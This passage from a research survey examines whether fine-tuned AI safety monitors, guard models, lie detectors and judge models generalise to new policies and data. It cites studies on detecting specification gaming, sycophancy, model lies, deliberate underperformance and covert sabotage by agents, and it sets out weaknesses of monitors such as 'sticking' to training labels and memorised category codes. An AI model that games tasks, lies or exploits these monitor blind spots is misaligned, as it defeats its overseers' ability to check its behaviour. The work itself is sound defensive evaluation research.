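To check whether training harmed the model's general abilities, Martin and Roger ran two tests on Qwen3-8B before and after training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, went from 0.854 to 0.856, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, went from 0.595 to 0.596. Both differences are within the margin of error.

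This is good evidence that the training didn't cause catastrophic forgetting in the broad sense. A model that had lost much of its grammar, factual knowledge or ability to follow instructions would have done worse on at least one of the tests. But the evidence covers only one model, one dataset and one training method, and neither test involves applying a written policy to a conversation.

### Overflowing and sticking

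Martin and Roger found two ways that models trained on a single task stopped following the prompt. In both cases, the model seemed to have learned its task from the training examples and to be relying on what it had learned instead of the prompt.

In one failure, called overflowing, a model trained on the narrow question of whether a conversation was a cyberattack also began to flag conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. Those conversations were harmful, but they were not cyberattacks, so the model should have answered no.

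This behaviour would have been right for every training example. The harmful conversations all involved cyber harm, and the harmless ones included authorised security work and lessons on recognising fraud. A rule to flag cyberattacks and a rule to flag anything harmful therefore gave the same labels. Separating the two rules would have required some training conversations about other harms labelled "no".

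The other failure, sticking, appears when the question changes but the conversations look like the training data. Martin and Roger took a model trained to detect harm, showed it similar conversations and asked, "Is the user French?" The model kept answering "yes" when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had learned to detect. Before training, it had answered correctly.

Martin and Roger measured the model's confidence as its log-odds, log(p_yes / p_no), where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers. A positive value means the model favours "yes". An example with invented numbers shows how sticking can arise. Suppose an English speaker asks for help with a cyberattack, and the starting model gives log-odds of −4 that the user is French, a probability of about 2%. If training adds 7 to the log-odds whenever a classification prompt contains a conversation about cyber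 harm, the log-odds become 3. The trained model then answers "yes" with a probability of about 95%, even if its estimate of the user's nationality hasn't changed.

With the same numbers, the general scores can stay flat. An IFEval task might ask for a short letter without commas. It contains no classification prompt and no cyber harm, so it doesn't trigger the extra 7, and neither do exam questions. A developer who ran only those two tests would conclude that the model still followed instructions, even though it had stopped following them on the kind of text it was going to monitor.

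Martin and Roger's fine-tuned models did just as well with a paraphrase of the training question, but so would a model that ignored the prompt. Testing whether a model's answers depend on the question requires a question with a different correct answer.

The theory of hidden abilities predicts that a monitor should have the most trouble with prompts that resemble its training prompts but ask for something else, and sticking fits this prediction. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures but made classification slightly worse. That training is unlikely to have retaught the model to tell whether a user is French, so the ability was probably hidden rather than lost.

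The two failures also make the 75% figure harder to interpret. A model that had gone from flagging cyber harm to flagging harm in general would flag an agent that secretly sabotages its user's system, whether or not it had understood the new prompt. Part of the transfer may therefore come from the model following the new criteria less closely. The agent test can't separate this from applying the prompt correctly, because the prompt and a general suspicion of harm mostly lead to the same verdict. A prompt that permitted some suspicious-looking actions would separate them.

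It is also unclear how often these failures would matter in practice. Martin and Roger trained on one task with one prompt, which is the easiest way to teach a model to ignore the prompt. Few operators would ask a cyber-harm monitor about nationality. Overflowing is more likely to come up, since a company may well run separate monitors for different harms and want each to apply only its own policy.

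### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

Transfer was much weaker in a study of monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test set of 3,010 answers in pairs, each with one answer that misbehaves and one that doesn't. The misbehaviour falls into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code
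- **Sycophancy and bias**, such as giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it
- **Specification gaming**, which means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task

They also collected 153,581 training examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on all of them or on one kind at a time, using LoRA at rank 16 for one pass through the data. They wanted to know whether a monitor trained on misbehaviour that is easy to collect can learn to recognise subtler kinds. They used specification gaming as the unseen category.

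The starting model missed 59% of the insecure code. After training on insecure code, it missed almost none and wrongly flagged only 3% of the secure programs, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Training on sycophantic answers to questions produced a monitor that missed little in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless answers. After training on the full dataset, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the starting model.

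Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains stay largely within similar kinds of misbehaviour. However, a monitor's miss rate may rise simply because it flags less of everything, not because it has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3-8B helps to check this. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate, then the share of verdicts that would be correct with equal numbers of good and bad answers.

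| Qwen3-8B monitor | Insecure code | Sycophantic answers to questions | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15% / 40% / 73% | 60% / 5% / 68% | 43% / 47% / 55% |
| Trained on insecure code | 0% / 3% / 98% | 71% / 9% / 60% | 90% / 1% / 55% |
| Trained on sycophantic answers to questions | 6% / 76% / 59% | 16% / 18% / 83% | 15% / 79% / 53% |
| Trained on the full dataset | 0% / 1% / 99% | 19% / 10% / 86% | 78% / 1% / 61% |

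On specification gaming, training on insecure code doubled the miss rate but left the share of correct verdicts at 55%, not much better than guessing. The starting model had little ability to tell good answers from bad, flagging about half of the good ones and slightly more than half of the bad ones. After training on insecure code, it flagged hardly anything. The model trained on the full dataset missed far more than the starting model but made fewer mistakes overall. These look more like changes in the threshold for flagging than lost abilities.

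The other losses look more real. Correct verdicts on sycophancy fell from 68% to 60% after training on insecure code, and correct verdicts on insecure code fell from 73% to 59% after training on sycophancy. A different threshold might still recover some of the loss, and AUC would show how much.

The prompt's wording may explain part of the narrowness. The benchmark's basic prompt describes the task as a "safety and integrity audit" but never defines misbehaviour, so the definition came from the training examples. If only insecure code was labelled as misbehaviour in those examples, the model could reasonably pass a program that cheats on its tests but has no security flaw. This resembles sticking, since the program looks like the training data but the intended question is different. A monitor with a definition of specification gaming in its prompt might have done better, though Martin and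 Roger's results suggest that it could have ignored the definition.

### Lie detectors

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) measured lie detection with AUC, so a changed threshold can't explain its results. The researchers collected lies that language models told in 12 kinds of situation. The lies included denying an ability the model had, agreeing with a user's mistake, and inventing a reason for an answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to judge in one token whether they had lied. The method was close to Martin and Roger's, with LoRA at rank 16 and about 5,000 examples from each group of lies.

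On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely higher than the same model scored with a prompt alone. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't close the gap.

Transfer depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped a detector recognise models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on false factual statements didn't help it recognise lies told during role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that each detector learned the surface form of its training examples, such as a denial or an agreement, instead of a general idea of deceit.

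Noisy labels are another possible explanation, because a detector can't learn a general concept from examples that don't consistently illustrate it. To count as a lie, an answer had to contradict the one the model gave when asked neutrally, but a model may change its answer at random or because a role has changed what it takes to be true. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed.

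On average, the fine-tuned detectors did slightly better than the starting model even on new kinds of lie, so they had failed to gain a general skill rather than forgotten one. A developer who saw only the 0.95 would still badly overestimate how well the detector handles an unfamiliar lie.

### A small model that lost general accuracy

The clearest sign of a general loss comes from much smaller models. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a family of monitors that detect both unsafe content and personal information. They are encoders that read a text together with a list of possible labels and score every label in one pass, without generating text.

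Omni, the largest version, has 209 million parameters. It started from GLiNER2, a general model that sorts texts into whatever categories the user supplies and finds names of people, places and other things. Minko and colleagues trained Omni for three passes through 467,273 examples, minus a small share held out for validation. Many examples had several labels, for harm, attacks, intent, tone and personal information. Its average F1 score on safety tests rose from 66.6 to 76.9.

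They then tested Omni on three tasks outside safety. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In Banking77, it identifies which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has. In CrossNER, it finds and classifies names in texts from five fields, such as politics and music.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 accuracy | Banking77 accuracy | CrossNER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
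| GLiNER2 | about 0.2 billion | 0.86 | 0.70 | 59.0 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 0.74 | 0.59 | 51.4 |
| GLiNER Guard, text and labels together | 147 million | 0.62 | 0.08 | 13.6 |
| GLiNER Guard, text and labels separately | 145 million | 0.50 | 0.01 | 14.7 |

Omni scored lower than GLiNER2 on all three tasks and in all five fields of CrossNER. On SST-2, where guessing would score 0.50, Omni's margin over guessing was about a third smaller than GLiNER2's.

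The two compact versions did far worse, but their scores don't show forgetting, because these models had never learned the general skill of sorting texts by arbitrary labels. Minko and colleagues built them by training mmBERT-small, a multilingual encoder without that skill, directly on the safety data, rather than starting from GLiNER2. The score of 0.01 on Banking77 is what guessing among 77 answers would give, which shows that safety labels alone didn't teach the skill.

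The size of Omni's loss is also uncertain. The GLiNER2 scores match those that *GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) reports for a model with 205 million parameters, but Omni started from the multilingual version of GLiNER2, which has 209 million. If the published scores belong to a version other than the multilingual one, part of the gap may have existed before any safety training. Running the three tests on the multilingual version would show whether it did.

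Minko and colleagues tested the multilingual version on finding personal information in Russian texts. Its F1 score, averaged over 13 types of information, was 68.8, compared with 72.8 for Omni. Omni's training covered personal information, so the improvement isn't surprising. Any loss seems to have been in abilities that the training data didn't cover.

### What these comparisons can and cannot show

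Most rankings of monitors compare products that usually differ in size, pretraining and design as well as in safety training, so a gap between their scores has many possible causes. When the same model takes the same test with the same prompt before and after monitor training, any difference beyond chance must come from the training.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the starting score understates what the model can do. GPT-OSS-20B did no better than chance when Martin and Roger made it answer without its usual reasoning. Training then appeared to help enormously, but much of the gain may have come from getting used to the format. A low starting score can also hide a loss, because if the prompt fails to bring out an ability the model has, training can destroy that ability without lowering the score.

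These comparisons also cannot show that narrow training caused a loss, because further training on any topic can make a model forget. A fair control would be a copy of the starting model trained for just as long on varied text. If the copy lost as much accuracy as Omni, the length or intensity of the training would be a more likely cause than its narrow subject. Minko and colleagues ran no such control. Martin and Roger's film-review model is a kind of control, but they used it to study gains, not losses.

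Results from one training run may also not hold for the next. Martin and Roger found that performance depended strongly on the learning rate and that the best rate differed between datasets. Two developers using the same data and starting model but different learning rates could therefore produce monitors that have lost different amounts of general language understanding.

The four studies differ in several ways at once, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret.

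| Study | Starting model | Weights trained | Tests outside the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Qwen3, 8 to 235 billion parameters | LoRA, rank 32 | General instructions, exam questions, new monitoring tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | LoRA, rank 16 | Other kinds of misbehaviour |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Gemma-3, up to 27 billion | LoRA, rank 16 | Other kinds of lie |
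| Minko and colleagues | GLiNER2, 0.2 billion | Apparently all | Sentiment, customers' purposes, names |

Size could explain why Omni lost general accuracy and Qwen3-8B didn't. Omni has about one-fortieth as many parameters, and a small network has less capacity to learn a new task without getting worse at others. Size is a weaker explanation for the narrow gains, since Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern at 4 and 8 billion parameters and Hopkins and colleagues saw limited transfer at 27 billion.

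The training method is another possible cause. Minko and colleagues set learning rates for both the encoder and the output layers and list no LoRA settings, so they probably changed all of Omni's weights. The other groups used LoRA, which often causes less forgetting, but it didn't prevent overflowing or sticking or make the lie detectors general.

The choice of test probably matters most. IFEval and MMLU-Pro are very unlike monitor training, whereas Omni's tests were close to its training tasks. Omni had learned to label tone, intent and personal information, and was tested on labeling sentiment, customers' purposes and other kinds of names. If training interferes most with tasks that resemble the training data but need different answers, a loss should appear on these tests. Martin and Roger's results support this explanation. In one study, using one training method, they found flat scores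 on exam questions but also a monitor that answered "yes" when asked whether a user was French.

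## Guard models compared with their starting models on unseen policies

Martin and Roger trained each of their narrowest monitors on one task with one prompt, so it isn't very surprising that those monitors sometimes ignored a new question. Many released guard models ought to do better, because their developers trained them with a replaceable policy in the prompt. Testing them on an unseen policy shows whether this training works, with the general-purpose model from the same family as the baseline.

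Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared five guard models with their starting models on unseen policies, then fine-tuned two small models themselves. Under a new policy, the guards often missed more violations than their starting models did, but there were exceptions. Some of the difference may come from a stricter threshold for flagging violations rather than weaker understanding.

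### Five guards and a policy from finance

The unseen policy came from Bloomberg. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that general lists of harms leave out risks that matter to regulated firms. A broker's chatbot might reveal confidential information that affects a share price, or recommend an investment that doesn't suit the client. A benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts specialised advice if it carries a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for financial firms. The same reply can therefore be safe under the MLCommons policy but violate Bloomberg's.

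Liu and colleagues used an updated version of the Bloomberg data, called FinancialRisk, and three other sets of prompts.

| Test set | Categories | Test prompts | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 | 1,964 | Seen |
| AILuminate | 14 | 1,204 | Seen |
| Do-Not-Answer | 12 | 939 | Mixed |
| FinancialRisk | 8 | 2,333 | Unseen |

"Seen" means that the categories resemble those on the MLCommons list, which many guard models follow in training. The finance policy has a few familiar categories, such as defamation and personal information, alongside new ones such as financial services misconduct.

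The guards were Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), Google's ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion) and IBM's Granite Guardian (8 billion). Liu and colleagues put each test set's policy into each guard's usual prompt and compared each guard with an instruction-tuned model from the same family.

Only some of these pairs compare a guard with its starting model. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from a base Llama model that had been trained on broad text but not yet to follow instructions. The Instruct model it is paired with came from the same base but had different further training. If the Instruct model applies a new policy better, instruction training may have taught it an ability that the guard never had. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian started from instruction-tuned models, so a gap in those pairs is better evidence that the guard lost an ability.

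The prompting also differed. Llama Guard and the general models read the whole policy at once, whereas ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian judged one category at a time, and Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if any category got a "yes". Judging categories separately gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. A guard that wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of harmless prompts in each of eight categories would flag about 15% of them if the errors were independent.

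### Results under the new policies

On the finance policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an F1 of 0.81. Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 0.65 according to the paper's results table and 0.62 according to its text. Liu and colleagues' results do not uniformly support their conclusion that guards consistently do worse than general models on unseen policies. Llama-Guard-3-1B scored 0.58, slightly above Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 0.54, and Granite Guardian was only a little behind the general model it was paired with.

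About half the finance prompts break the policy, so a model that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. Llama-Guard-3-8B and both 1-billion-parameter models had a lower F1 than that. They may still be more useful than a monitor that flags everything, because operators need few false alarms and F1 gives little weight to false alarms. But both 1-billion-parameter models scored so low that the 0.04 difference between them is weak evidence that the guard understands the finance policy better than its starting model.

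Several guards were better at naming the violated category than the models they were paired with. Llama-Guard-3-8B had higher F1 scores than its pair on five of the eight finance categories, including misconduct (0.66 against 0.45), so it was probably making some use of the new definitions. It scored lower on the other three, including inappropriate language (0.26 against 0.74) and counterfactual narratives (0.08 against 0.49).

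The appendix adds two test sets. MedSafetyBench has 900 prompts that violate principles of medical ethics, and AIR-BENCH 2024 has 4,395 prompts that break rules drawn from government regulations and company policies. Liu and colleagues ran only the Llama models on these sets and reported no result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the larger guard can't be compared with its starting model here.

| Model | Medical recall | Regulatory recall | Medical category F1 | Regulatory category F1 |
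|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Aegis | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The smaller guard missed far more unsafe prompts than its general-purpose counterpart on both sets. But every prompt in both is unsafe, so a model could reach a recall of 1.00 by flagging everything. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct caught 90% of the regulatory violations but was very poor at naming them, which suggests that it may simply flag a lot of prompts. Testing whether a model can distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones would require harmless prompts from the same fields.

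### A stricter threshold or weaker understanding

Precision and recall give some evidence about whether a guard has become worse at telling violations from harmless text or only has a stricter threshold, which its operator can change.

On finance, ShieldGemma-2B had higher precision and lower recall than its starting model. A stricter threshold usually has this effect because the model stops flagging the cases it was least sure about, which tend to include a larger share of its false alarms. ShieldGemma-2B may therefore have kept all of its starting model's ability to apply the policy.

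Llama-Guard-3-8B had the same precision as its pair and much lower recall, which is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with invented results close to the real F1 scores:

| | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 80 | 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Guard | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

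Raising the general model's threshold until it also flags only 50 harmful prompts would drop the flagged prompts with the lowest scores. If the scores carry any information, a disproportionately large share of the dropped prompts will be harmless, so fewer harmless ones will remain than the 10 or so left by dropping prompts at random. The model might then flag 50 harmful and 4 harmless prompts, a precision of 0.93. In that case, the guard separates the two groups less well, because it flags 10 harmless prompts at the same recall.

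Llama Guard has the same precision as the general model but much lower recall, which suggests that it is worse at this task and not merely applying a higher threshold. This argument would fail if the general model gave nearly the same score to every prompt it flagged, because raising its threshold would then drop prompts almost at random.

Llama-Guard-3-8B missed a larger share of violations than the general model it was paired with in all eight finance categories and all 12 Do-Not-Answer categories. Liu and colleagues point out that guards had the most trouble with categories unlike those in training. For example, Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 92% of the prompts about misleading information. But the general model missed 61% of these, so the category seems to be hard for any model. However, the widest gaps between the two on Do-Not-Answer were in adult content and hate speech, which are both on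 the list of harms that Llama Guard 3 was trained on. The guard missed 71% of the adult content prompts and the general model missed none. For hate speech, the guard missed 74% and the general model missed 9%.

Trouble with new concepts can't explain failures on such familiar ones. The guard may have a stricter threshold for everything, or it may apply the definitions from its training when the new policy uses different ones. Two policies can have a category with the same name but different coverage. For instance, Aegis labels a request for a list of "perverse words to call someone" as safe, though its policy has a category for harassment. A policy with a broader definition of harassment would forbid the same request. If a guard kept applying the old definition, that would resemble the sticking that Martin and Roger found.

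Liu and colleagues don't report AUC, which would settle much of this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If ShieldGemma-2B had the same AUC as its starting model, its lower recall would be mostly due to where the threshold was set. If Llama-Guard-3-8B had a lower AUC than its starting model, moving the threshold wouldn't close the whole gap. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same distinction for probes and similar detectors.

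A tester who has the model's weights can easily get the scores needed for AUC. For Llama Guard, the tester can record the probability that the first token is "unsafe". The same method works for the general models, which write a similar rating inside a short structured answer. For ShieldGemma, the tester could take the highest "yes" probability among the categories.

Applying a fixed threshold to the models' probabilities would also remove some noise, because it would give the same verdict on every run. Liu and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes each verdict partly random. At this setting, a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 40% and "safe" 60% will answer "unsafe" about a third of the time.

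An unchanged AUC doesn't help an operator who can't find the right threshold. Choosing one requires labelled examples under the new policy, and a company that has just written the policy may have none. Reusing the old threshold is also risky, because the false positive rate may change. One test in *Beyond AUROC* checks whether a threshold set for a given false positive rate on one collection of harmless text keeps that rate on another.

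### Two small models before and after training on Aegis

The released guards differ from their paired models in many ways besides safety training, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, for five passes over 24,096 prompts from Aegis. Every example used the Aegis policy. The F1 scores below measure how well each model decides whether a prompt is safe.

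| Model | Aegis (seen) | Finance (unseen) | Seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B before | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B after | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B before | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B after | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

After training on the same data, Gemma gained 0.05 on the seen policy but lost 0.06 on the unseen finance policy. Llama gained 0.15 on the seen policy and 0.17 on the finance policy.

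Llama's gap between seen and unseen scores narrowed slightly during training, from 0.18 to 0.16. Because Gemma's final gap is smaller (0.12), a developer who tested only the finished monitors might wrongly conclude that training had harmed Llama more. The effect of training on an unseen policy is the model's score on that policy after training minus its score before. The gap between seen and unseen scores does not isolate this effect, because it also depends on how hard the two tests are and how good the model was to begin with.

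Gemma may have got worse because it started out better at the task. Before training, it scored 0.81 on finance, whereas Llama scored less than it would have by flagging everything. Training could have taught Llama the basic task of checking a prompt against a list, or just the answer format, and that gain could have outweighed any damage to its understanding.

Llama's gain also came mostly from the easier parts of the finance policy. After training, it still missed 92% of the violations of financial impartiality and 74% of the confidential disclosures, but only 17% of the violations involving personal information. Aegis also contains the personal information category, so not all the harms in the new policy were new.

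The trained Llama model, however, raised very few false alarms. On finance, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.55. Half the prompts were harmful, so it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Some operators would prefer such a monitor to one with a higher F1 and many more false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on the Aegis data after duplicating examples to double its size. Precision on finance stayed at 0.99, while recall fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and F1 from 0.71 to 0.67. More training on the same policy seems to have made the model slightly less likely to flag violations of the new one, though the difference is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

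Both models became far worse at naming the violated category on finance. Llama's F1 for this task fell from 0.19 to 0.02, and Gemma's fell from 0.19 to 0.01. On Aegis, however, Llama's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.80. Liu and colleagues attribute the falls on finance to overfitting to the training policy.

The scores for individual categories suggest a more specific cause. The trained Llama model caught 83% of the finance prompts that violated the rule on personal information, but its F1 for naming that category was 0.02. Personal information is category S9 in Aegis but S7 in the finance policy, which has only eight categories and no S9. A model that had memorised the Aegis code would detect the violation but label it S9.

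Do-Not-Answer is a better test of this explanation. Illegal activity happens to be S3 in its policy, the same code that Aegis gives to criminal planning. The trained model's F1 for naming illegal activity was 0.76. For the other 11 categories it was 0.04 or less, including 0 for hate speech, which has different codes in the two policies. It's unlikely that the model could recognize illegal activity so well but not hate speech at all.

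Memorised codes may not fully explain Gemma's low scores. After training, its F1 was no higher than 0.15 on any test set except Aegis itself. That includes AILuminate, whose policy, as Liu and colleagues list it, shares many codes with Aegis. The prompts may have listed the codes in a different order, or Gemma may have learned some other behaviour.

If memorised codes are the main cause, the drop in category scores greatly overstates the loss of understanding, because the models can still recognise the harm but give the wrong code for it. A simple check would be to ask for the category's name instead of its code. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers when they trained the original Llama Guard to prevent such memorisation, but the plain fine-tuning on Aegis did not include this step. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policy during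 training.

### Models that improved at applying a supplied policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are guards trained to reason from whatever policy they receive. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares each guard with the gpt-oss model from which it was made. In one test, each prompt contained several policies, and a model scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The larger guard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for its starting model, and the smaller guard scored 43.6%, compared with 32.1%.

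This measure makes modest differences look large. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 80% of the time on each would get all five right 33% of the time, and at 86% this would rise to 47%. The guards still clearly improved, whereas Gemma got worse on finance. OpenAI doesn't say whether these policies were in the guards' training data, so the result shows that fine-tuning can improve how a model uses a supplied policy, but not necessarily one it hasn't seen before.

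Other abilities changed unevenly. On exam questions in 14 languages, the larger guard averaged 79.9% at medium reasoning effort and its starting model 79.3%. But in a test where the system message forbade a certain phrase and a user tried to trick the model into outputting it, the larger model's success rate fell from 0.912 to 0.807 and the smaller model's from 0.793 to 0.642. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. The drop may not matter to operators who use the guards only to classify text, but it is another case where exam scores didn't reflect a change in how a model follows instructions.

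Ordinary safety training doesn't always reduce performance on new rules. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for business chatbots, with rules such as "Do not give discounts", and tested whether a model could spot conversations that broke them. They trained Qwen3-4B on four standard safety datasets, first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its F1 rose from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard, a safety test, and from 26.7 to 33.3 on the business rules.

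The second gain is small, and the starting score was so low that a loss of ability might not show. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, scored 60.7 on the business rules without any safety training. When Hoover and colleagues instead trained the 4-billion-parameter model on varied rules, none of which appeared in the test, it scored 75.4. The smaller model could evidently learn to apply new rules, but safety data alone had taught it little about how to do this.

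*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found a much worse outcome for image monitors. It describes five models, each trained on a different policy. The model that learned the first policy from labelled examples called every image safe under the other four, and its accuracy on them was 0%. Reinforcement learning on the same data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A monitor that always gives the same answer might still produce scores that separate safe images from unsafe ones, so AUC would help to interpret this result too.

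General-purpose models also find new policies hard, so a guard's failure on one doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning damaged it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a model can check each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest level rewrites the rules around fictional concepts defined in the policy, so a model can't rely on ordinary ideas of harm. The best of the 10 general models, GPT-5.5, found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

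The finance policy is probably closer to the easier levels, since a general model already knows what defamation or misconduct means. A guard could pass that test using common knowledge and still fail under a policy with unfamiliar concepts. Scores also depend on how the tester presents the policy. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time instead of the whole policy, its score rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. In two of the families that Liu and colleagues tested, the guard read single categories while the general model read the full list, so those comparisons partly measure the effect of the format.

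### The same problem in fine-tuned judges

Researchers had already reported a similar problem in judge models, which grade the answers of other language models. Like a guard, a judge takes in criteria and a text and returns a short verdict. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from models in the Llama family.

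Each judge did well on its own kind of test. JudgeLM, which compares two answers, agreed with the reference verdict 82% of the time on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84%. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, agreed only 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test set. Its agreement rose to 54% when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, so the unfamiliar format caused much of its failure, but not all of it.

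The judges had also learned shortcuts. On four sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent, they chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their original format and gave the verdict straight away.

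Huang and colleagues tested whether the judges followed their instructions by asking them to assess one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy or toxicity, and then repeating the test with the original general prompt. The results were mostly similar. On a set of factual questions, the judge Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the general one. The researchers concluded that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions and become "task-specific classifiers".

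One of Huang and colleagues' own results does not fully support that conclusion. On a safety benchmark, Auto-J was right 87% of the time with the safety prompt and 72% with the general one, so it must have taken some account of the instructions. They also did not test the judges' starting models. GPT-4 is far larger than any of the judges, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023 may have been poor at assessing a single aspect of an answer even before fine-tuning.

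Another experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the comparison with classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, an encoder about one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data as the judges. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, while a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same training scored 82.4%. The larger model's knowledge of language therefore added almost nothing on familiar material. The test didn't require that knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the model had lost it.

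*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares fine-tuned judges with their starting models and reports that fine-tuning made their verdicts more robust on the easier of its tests. Both findings can be true, because a judge that has learned to apply one rule will give steadier verdicts than a general model but may also be harder to switch to another rule.

Newer judges are still less accurate on unfamiliar material. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from a pair. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. Judges trained on mathematics answers from older, weaker models were also less accurate on answers from newer models. Training on the newer answers instead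 raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

These drops have the same limitation as the gap between seen and unseen policies. A judge may have memorized the correct answers to its training questions, which makes new responses to those questions easy to grade. Its accuracy can therefore be lower on new questions even if training made it better at grading them.

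## The same monitor tested on familiar and new sources of data

A monitor that applies a policy well to familiar text can fail when the text comes from an unfamiliar source. To test for this, researchers compare the same monitor's scores on data like its training data and on data from other sources. They don't need the starting model, so anyone who can run the finished monitor can do the test. But without the starting model, a low score on new data has several possible explanations. Training may have destroyed an ability or never taught it, the new data may be harder, or the two sets may contain different shares of harmful text.

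### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Most developers test a classifier on a random sample held out from their data, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads.

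Fomin combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained probes on the activations of four language models. Each probe was a logistic regression, which gives every input feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Fomin tested the probes in two ways:

- **Five-fold cross-validation** shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into five parts. For each part, the tester trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that one, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing.
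- **Leave-one-dataset-out testing** withholds a whole dataset, trains on all the others and tests on the withheld one. The tester repeats this for each dataset and pools the results.

The probe's training data changes a little from round to round, but the language model and the training method stay the same.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
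| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation suggests that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one about 4 times in 1,000. When tested on datasets outside its training data, it did so about 88 times in 1,000.

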